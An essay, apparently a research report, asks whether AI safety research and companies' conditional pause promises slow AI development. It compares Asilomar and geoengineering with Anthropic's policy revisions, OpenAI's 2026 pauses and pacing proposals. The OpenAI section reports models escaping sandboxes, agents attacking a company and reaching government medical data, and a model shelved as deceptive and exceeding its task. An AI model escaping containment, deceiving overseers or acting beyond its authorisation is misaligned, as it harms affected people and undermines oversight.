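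About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to the estimated danger of each experiment. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological ones, such as Sydney Brenner's proposal to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. They considered a few experiments too dangerous to do. The organisers had kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda.

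The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. They bound only researchers whose institutions took NIH money. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team from Harvard flew to a military laboratory in England to try to clone the human insulin gene, because the guidelines required the strictest containment for this work. The attempt failed. That same year, the young company Genentech and its partners built the gene chemically, which faced much lighter restrictions, and got bacteria to make human insulin. Genentech's co-founder Herbert Boyer had signed Berg's letter.

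The NIH began relaxing the guidelines at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions. It had some good evidence for doing so. Specialists in infectious disease had concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. When researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, the DNA was far less infectious than the virus. But biologists had also lobbied hard against the dozen or more bills that members of Congress introduced in 1977 and 1978, and none of them became law.

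So the safety work restrained the field for a few years and then helped it advance. Without Asilomar, some biologists would have gone ahead sooner with fewer precautions, and Congress or city councils might have imposed stricter rules that were harder to remove. Cambridge, Massachusetts, did halt some of Harvard's experiments for several months in 1976. Guidelines written by scientists made it easier for lawmakers not to intervene.

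That could be a slippery slope or a sensible response to good news. We can't tell which from the history, because the evidence showed that the danger was smaller than people had feared. A harder test would have been evidence of a larger danger, arriving after companies had raised money and students had built careers on the technique. Corporate researchers already dominate AI, and Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists should agree on rules with the public before that happens in a field, because afterwards it would be too late.

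### An experiment that never flew

Solar geoengineering has moved much more slowly. In 2009 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, recommended that the country spend £100 million on research into climate intervention. Britain funded three projects on reflecting sunlight, which ended in 2014.

Bodansky and Parker (2021), in *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, cited Britain as evidence against the slippery slope. British leaders knew all about the technology, and a Conservative government might have been expected to prefer it to regulation, yet the research lapsed and the country's emissions fell by more than 30 percent after 2009. The research has since resumed, so the first part of that evidence no longer holds. *Who decides?* (2026), from the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes the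 agency's £56.8 million programme on cooling the climate, which is more than half of what the Royal Society wanted.

Bodansky and Parker's other example, ocean iron fertilization, is stronger. It means adding iron to the sea so that algae grow, absorb carbon dioxide and carry some of it to the depths when they die. Opponents warned that experiments would lead to use. Scientists ran more than a dozen, which cast doubt on how well the method worked and raised concerns about side effects. Funders then moved on to other ways of removing carbon. One study found that even among experts who wanted a mix of carbon removal methods, fewer than 10 percent would include iron fertilization. Bad results can therefore keep research from leading to use. They may not be the only reason in this case, because in 2008 countries had also agreed, under a treaty on dumping at sea, to allow iron fertilization only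 for legitimate research.

The best-known fight was over Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, or SCoPEx. The researchers wanted to release a tiny amount of reflective particles from a balloon and measure how they behaved. Jinnah, Talati and colleagues (2024) write in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* that it would have been the first outdoor experiment of its kind in the stratosphere. According to Bodansky and Parker, no one thought it posed an environmental risk. Opponents, including Indigenous groups and Greenpeace, objected to where it might lead, and in 2021 the Swedish Space Corporation called off a flight that would only have tested the equipment.

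*An Update on SCoPEx* (Shaw and Stock) reports that the team suspended work in August 2023. The lead researcher gave up the experiment in March 2024. ETC Group (2024), which had campaigned against it from the start, called this a victory and said that stopping open-air experiments was crucial. *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment* (Temple, 2024) quotes Gernot Wagner, who used to help run Harvard's geoengineering programme, as saying that the project had "widened the operating space" for younger researchers. Wagner meant this as praise, but it is also what opponents had feared, and it apparently happened without anyone releasing particles.

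In 2022, researchers launched the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, an open letter that asked governments to ban outdoor experiments, stop publicly funding research, refuse patents and promise never to use the technology. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) recounts.

The field continued after the letter and the end of SCoPEx. In October 2026 more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for three days to discuss intervening in the climate. Companies have also entered the field. In 2022 an American start-up called Make Sunsets began releasing balloons filled with sulphur dioxide and selling "cooling credits", and in 2025 Stardust, which is developing its own reflective particles, raised $60 million from investors.

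Research may have helped make geoengineering respectable, but the people involved also give another reason. Joshua Elliott, whose programme organised the Reykjavik meeting, told Heatmap News that the world had passed every reasonable threshold for a safe climate, and he called Donald Trump's second election a "nail in the coffin". If he is right, the failure to cut emissions did more than any experiment to make geoengineering respectable. Separating the two causes would require comparing countries with similar climate worries but different amounts of research.

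Supporters of research argue that it is also the best defence against misuse. Wagner said that when responsible researchers hold back, they leave room for irresponsible people with "all sorts of crazy ideas". Bodansky and Parker describe a scenario in which a desperate government with no reliable evidence rushes into using an untested method. Make Sunsets seems to fit Wagner's warning, but its founder said a science fiction novel had partly inspired him, and a Harvard balloon experiment seems unlikely to have stopped him.

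Small groups may not be the main danger. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, is more concerned about governments and companies that pursue the technology for strategic advantage while regulation lags behind. Research gives them practice with the technology. It is also partly a defence, since even a country that never wants to use geoengineering may want to know what a neighbour's programme would do to it.

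ARIA's programme used three simulated crises to test how governments might behave. In them, 35 academics, policy experts and others played governments and other parties. None of the groups could agree on rules for spraying particles into the stratosphere. They also disagreed about where research ended and use began, and the players representing governments exploited this to protect their own countries' experiments. These were role-playing exercises, but they suggest how research could gradually become use, because a promise to allow research and forbid use is weak if each country decides for itself which one it is doing.

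No country has yet used solar geoengineering to cool the planet. The history supports the claim that research attracts more researchers and money, but it does not show that research leads to use.

### Is it too late to stop AI?

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He thought the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that the technology had probably been inevitable since the invention of the transistor. He argued that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and that authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped. He saw no way to convince those countries to stop. He saw a path only to a "slight moderation", in which democracies would deny their rivals advanced chips for a few years and use the lead to build more carefully.

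Only some of these reasons depend on what people believe. A simple recipe works or fails whatever people think of it, but expecting a race can help cause one, as in Carlsmith's example of two rival countries. If American officials are sure that China would refuse a halt, they won't offer one, and when no agreement appears they will think they were right. They could test that belief by making a serious offer.

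In the same essay, Amodei calls the belief that AI will inevitably bring doom false and "self-fulfilling", but he doesn't consider whether the same might be true of the belief that nobody can stop AI. His plan to withhold chips from China also weakens his case a little. If it can hold China back for years, advanced AI depends on equipment that governments can control, which should make an agreement easier to police. He could answer that export controls, unlike an agreement, don't need China's consent, and that China will eventually make its own chips.

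In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz complained that Amodei had affirmed his commitment to racing and ruled out doing very much, on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless. Eight months later, Amodei was calling for the industry to slow down.

Other critics think talk of inevitability has already affected lawmakers. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that such talk gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands". Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for this effect in six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired them, said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. Leach concludes that the logic of inevitability led Blumenthal to treat slowing AI down as impossible.

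The hearings show that senators and executives talked alike, but not who persuaded whom. Leach quotes both Senator Cory Booker and an executive from the chip company Nvidia saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, but Booker said it at the first hearing and the executive at the third. Blumenthal had doubts about a pause but still supported regulation. In September 2023 he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to have a licence to develop the most advanced AI.

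The hearings also don't fit well with the idea that safety researchers spread this belief. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who both testified about the dangers of AI, had signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause, and Blumenthal acknowledged that experts wanted one. Yet Russell also helped explain why nobody would agree to a pause when he told the senators that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward".

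In *On Inevitability*, Borretti (2026) makes the charge against people who work on AI safety. He writes that a typical safety organisation predicts on its website that superhuman AI will arrive within a few years and promises to help it go well, without asking whether anyone should prevent it. He argues that people who take its arrival for granted will keep searching for a way to make it safe even if there isn't one.

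His reasons for thinking that superintelligence isn't inevitable are fairly good. He notes that advancing the frontier takes hundreds of billions of dollars and a small group of experts who move between the same few companies. Even North Korea built a nuclear weapon, whereas only the United States and China are in the race for advanced AI. He also points out that something can be certain to happen eventually, as death is, without having to happen soon. He is less convincing when he says that only two companies count, since Chinese developers are close enough behind to take advantage of any pause that left them out.

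He also generalizes too much about safety researchers. He asks whether they would start lobbying against superintelligence if they came to think nobody could make it safe, and answers "Probably not". But one of the people he quotes as wanting an aligned superintelligence is Nate Soares of MIRI, which, for much the same reason, turned from alignment research to campaigning for a halt.

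## Have conditional promises changed what AI companies do?

In his second essay on pacing, published in November 2026, Amodei again called stopping AI development infeasible, but he also wrote that if Anthropic no longer believed AI could be safe, "we would stop". This is a conditional commitment, a promise to do something if a particular danger sign appears. AI companies have made more detailed commitments of this kind since 2023. If they work, a company can keep building while the danger is low and stop before it gets too high.

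A complete promise of this kind has four parts. The company names a measurable danger sign, such as a model's score on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. It says what it will do in response, such as pausing training until its security is better. Someone checks whether the sign has appeared and whether the company has responded. Finally, the company loses something if it breaks the promise. Of these four parts, Amodei's sentence includes only the response.

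### When a promise makes a difference

Suppose tests show that a model is dangerous, and let C be what the company would lose by pausing, in sales and in its lead over competitors. Its leaders value preventing the harm at V, so they would pause without a promise if V is larger than C. If they have promised to pause, breaking the promise brings a loss of K through fines, lawsuits or reduced trust, but only if outsiders find out, which happens with probability q. They therefore pause if V + qK is larger than C. The promise changes what the company does only when C is between V and V + qK.

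For example, suppose V is $1 billion, C is $3 billion and K is $5 billion. If outsiders have an even chance of catching a broken promise, the company pauses, because 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5, which is more than 3. If the chance is one in five, the total is only 2, and the company carries on. If rivals would take so many customers during the pause that C rose to $7 billion, the company would carry on even if it were certain to be caught, because the total would be only 6.

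A promise therefore needs to meet four conditions. The company has to fix the trigger in advance, because if it can decide after the test what counts as dangerous, it never has to break its word. Stopping has to be a real option, so C can't be ruinous. Outsiders have to verify what the company does, or q is close to zero. And the company mustn't be able to rewrite the promise alone, because it could then avoid the penalty and face only the smaller embarrassment of announcing a revision.

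These conditions would bind one company. To change the course of a technology, a promise also has to bind the rivals that could take that company's place. Biologists kept to their 1974 moratorium even though there was no formal penalty for breaking it, but they had far less money at stake than AI companies do.

### A pause or a licence to continue?

When Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, AI safety researchers disagreed about whether to welcome it. Hubinger, who already worked at Anthropic, argued on LessWrong that such policies were a better kind of pause than the six-month one an open letter had requested that March, because a pause of fixed length ends whether or not anyone has made progress. A scaling policy sets out what a company has to achieve before it continues, and governments can later require the same of every company.

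Karnofsky, who then worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, would have preferred the whole world to pause AI development at once. He supported scaling policies as a compromise with people who were less worried. Someone who thinks AI is harmless can agree to stop if tests show it is dangerous, because they don't expect that result.

Siméon Campos, who runs the French organisation SaferAI, thought the policies left out the basics of risk management. They didn't specify how large a chance of catastrophe a company would accept, and they were vague about the more dangerous levels. He complained that they let companies continue by default while sounding responsible, and feared governments would accept them in place of stricter rules. Christiano defended the policies but thought a lasting, enforced, worldwide pause would reduce the risk further.

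Because most people on both sides wanted laws, much of the dispute was about whether voluntary promises would lead to legislation or replace it. According to GovAI, companies' voluntary frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. But SB 53 doesn't set conditions under which developers must stop, so it didn't make the promise to pause legally binding.

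### Anthropic rewrites its promise

Under its first policy, Anthropic would stop developing and deploying a model that was about to reach a new level of capability if the required protections weren't ready. The policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures, in wording quoted by PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

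The policy led Anthropic to add its filters to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. But eight days before that release, version 2.2 of the policy took effect and narrowed the security standard for the same level. Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop theft by employees who already had access to the systems that handle a model's weights. That kind of theft is very hard to prevent, and the old standard may have been unrealistic, but Anthropic changed it just before having to meet it.

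Version 3.0 followed on 24 February 2026, without the promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry, then separately lists what the company will do alone. Those commitments now centre on a roadmap of safety goals and on Risk Reports, with a procedure for outside review. According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic had found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected. For example, a test may show that a model knows a lot of biology, but not whether it could help a terrorist.

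*Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a fictional scenario on LessWrong, quotes an appendix on competitors as requiring Anthropic to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" while it has a lead. The delay ends when Anthropic has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or when it loses its lead. Since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, the delay would rarely last longer than that.

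Anthropic's main reason for the change was that pausing alone could backfire. It argued in its announcement that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Anthropic had hoped the industry would agree about the risks by then, but the industry had not. It also told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

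Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, defended the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset that the policy no longer seemed like a way of "binding ourselves to the mast". He conceded that people could easily have got that impression, although the policy had always allowed for revision.

Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that some now consider AI companies' safety promises worthless, and that many expect Anthropic to make an effort only where it doesn't interfere much with business. Max Tegmark, the physicist whose Future of Life Institute published the 2023 open letter, blamed the companies for the race they now cite as an excuse. In Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, he says the race might not have escalated if the companies had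 pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

Anthropic's argument about pausing alone is reasonable, but it was just as reasonable in 2023, when the company already had competitors. Dangerous models were years away then, so the promise demanded little. Dropping it shows that the company could rewrite the policy when keeping the promise began to look burdensome, though not that Anthropic was about to have to pause. Anthropic published three more versions between April and the end of May. Some rewriting is sensible, because nobody in 2023 could have written good tests for the models of 2026. But outsiders can't know which version will be in force when a dangerous model arrives.

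### What OpenAI held back

OpenAI has stopped work on models several times without having made a well-known promise to do so. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated testing environment. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the company was also slowing down releases. OpenAI says it also paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, again after an agent escaped.

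Safety wasn't the only pressure on the company. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and that Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening action in the Senate. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reports that by September OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company that short of computing power loses less by pausing a training run, because it can use the chips to serve customers.

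The clearest case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. On 28 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release, the company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back. It also did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within its authorised task and one of whether it reported honestly what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

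OpenAI seems to have cancelled a nearly finished product because of what its safety tests found. That is better evidence than any published policy that safety research can restrain a company. The cancellation also hurt OpenAI. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that the news came a day before the company's annual developer event, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He expects people to call it a publicity stunt, but notes that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

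Almost everything known about the decision comes from OpenAI. The news coverage doesn't reveal how badly the model scored, what the passing threshold was, or whether anyone had set it before seeing the results. The threshold may have been the previous model's performance. If so, it was low, because GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale even though the AI Security Institute had just reported that it attacked simulated targets without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI also didn't stop development when it cancelled the release. It kept the base model it had used for GPT-6.1 Astra and planned to build later versions on it.

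Jackson gave OpenAI credit for the decision but thought no private company should be making it. OpenAI's agents had also got into Australian government medical data, and the company seemingly didn't tell officials for weeks. If so, the delay suggests that OpenAI is a poor judge of its own promises.

### Three steps, one of them taken

Amodei proposed a way for outsiders to check in September 2026, as the first of three steps towards pacing AI:

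1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees. They verify that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to judge how it trains its models as well as how the finished models behave.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI can advance unchecked. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support, since competition law restricts what rivals can agree.
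3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, allowing for how hard it would be to verify.

Only the first step binds Anthropic alone. The company committed to it immediately, and Amodei compared it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The first step makes broken promises easier to detect. But an evaluator can only check promises the company has made, and this step includes no promise to slow down.

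OpenAI was considering something like the second step at about the same time. Siddiqui reports that Altman talked to his staff that September about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, although agreement might be hard to reach.

Amodei's November essay adds some detail to the second step by proposing five principles for an American law. Companies would have to assess a model's risks whenever they start to train it or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it, and embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The government could block training as well as releases. The last two principles are a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and pacing frontier development in general. Amodei also wants any federal law mainly to set minimum requirements that states can add to, whereas Anthropic's earlier draft bill would have overridden parts of state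 law.

The speed limit is the most concrete part. A company that finished a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to improve later ones. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier".

Suppose each new model makes research 50 percent faster, but researchers must wait 14 days to use it. During the wait, they do work that would have taken 9.3 days with the new model, so each wait delays them by 4.7 days. After six such models, they would be about four weeks behind. If the company instead released many small improvements and decided that none of them advanced the frontier, it would never have to wait.

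Anthropic also has a strong reason to keep any wait short. Mowshowitz concluded from its prospectus that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

### Six weeks

In his November essay, Amodei announced a delay to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The company moved the start from November to January because it had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time. No incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei was willing to extend it.

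One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post, asked how anyone could tell the pause from safety-washing, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and had other work for its chips anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. A third said Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which would be odd if the pause were just for show.

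Even if the delay is real, it may matter less than it sounds. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates for the AI Futures Project that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks the model he used understates this slightly. The 14-day wait has a larger estimated effect. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, Lifland's median estimate is that full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these figures come from one forecasting model, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain.

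Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Both men could be right, because six weeks may use up most of a company's lead and still hardly affect when dangerous AI arrives. But Amodei concedes in a footnote that Anthropic's strategy, the race to the top, still works to some extent for a company in second place. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this as a reason for Anthropic to race less hard, especially as he thinks the safety standard it is leading others towards is "woefully inadequate".

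### Limits on intelligence

Altman and Brockman proposed a different kind of condition on the same day as Amodei's essay. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they wrote that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, but that companies should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company could pass each limit only after showing it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing.

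They suggested perplexity as a measure, which their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward about a week earlier, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). During pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text. Its penalty for each prediction is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the correct piece, and its loss is the average penalty. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as unsure, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely pieces of text, so lower perplexity means better predictions.

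Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him accepting that this would show competitors where the company stood. The scores also let outsiders check whether anything had slowed down. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. A limit set 0.05 below the best existing model would have left more than two years to prepare at the old rate, but leaves less than four months at the new one.

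Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit in their proposal should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to those that didn't. They argued that the rules had to be shared so that cautious companies wouldn't fall behind, and said OpenAI's September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

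Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures too and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. He argues that it misses much of what makes models capable, because it doesn't account for the reinforcement learning after pretraining that teaches them to write code and solve scientific problems. Companies could also game it easily, and a limit on loss would push them to do more reinforcement learning, which could keep improving their models without crossing the limit.

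OpenAI's figures also work poorly as a common yardstick because the company measured them on its own private code, which other companies can't use. A limit shared across companies would need a set of text that none of them had trained on, and someone to keep that text secret.

### Years of delay

The AI Futures Project supports much of Amodei's proposed law but thinks it can't make the risk very small. Lifland writes that making the risk that small would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the safety work takes five years, the United States can't finish it within that lead, so it needs an agreement with China.

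Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. His plan is also conditional, but it makes stopping the default, whereas Anthropic's policy lets development continue until someone finds a danger.

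He also prefers capping the computing power that companies spend on AI research, rather than blocking models whose safety hasn't kept up with their capabilities. The science of assessing risk is so immature that decisions to block a model will involve disputed judgements. An inspector can count chips without settling those disputes.

Lifland and Amodei disagree partly about how much safety is enough. Amodei expects an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly, which could be true even if making the risk very small took ten years. Lifland's estimate of many years is also a judgement, and nobody has shown how long alignment will take. But if Lifland is right, no promise by an American company, however well enforced, can provide enough time.

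### Scoring the promises

| Promise or decision | Trigger fixed in advance | Stopping is a real option | Outsiders verify | Company can't rewrite it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 policy | Partly, as later levels were vague | Doubtful if rivals continued | Hardly | No |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Partly | Only while it leads | Partly, through outside review | No |
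| OpenAI's pauses in August and September | None known | Yes, it paused | No | No |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Bar not public | Yes, for one model | No | No |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | No, it raised its standard first | Yes, for one stage of training | Possibly, through embedded evaluators | No |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Yes, but it decides which models count | Yes | Possibly, through embedded evaluators | No |
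| Altman and Brockman's limits | Not yet | If rivals agree | Nobody named | Depends on the agreement |
| Amodei's proposed law | For the waiting period | Yes, as American rivals must wait too | Yes | Yes |
| AI Futures Project's international deal | Pause comes first | If China agrees | It would have to | Yes |

No voluntary promise meets the last condition. Companies stopped in 2026, but mostly at their leaders' discretion after an incident or a bad test result. In terms of the earlier formula, V was larger than C, and they would probably have stopped without a promise. This is fairly good evidence that safety findings can change what companies do, but much weaker evidence that promises can. The best example of a promise making a difference is the filters on Claude Opus 4, which allowed a release to go ahead.

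In theory, a law would work better than conditional promises, but companies lobby legislators, who can weaken a law after passing it. A law would also leave Chinese companies free to continue developing AI.

When Anthropic's delay ends in January, the embedded evaluators could report whether pretraining stopped, what standard of alignment and security the company set itself, and whether it met that standard before resuming.
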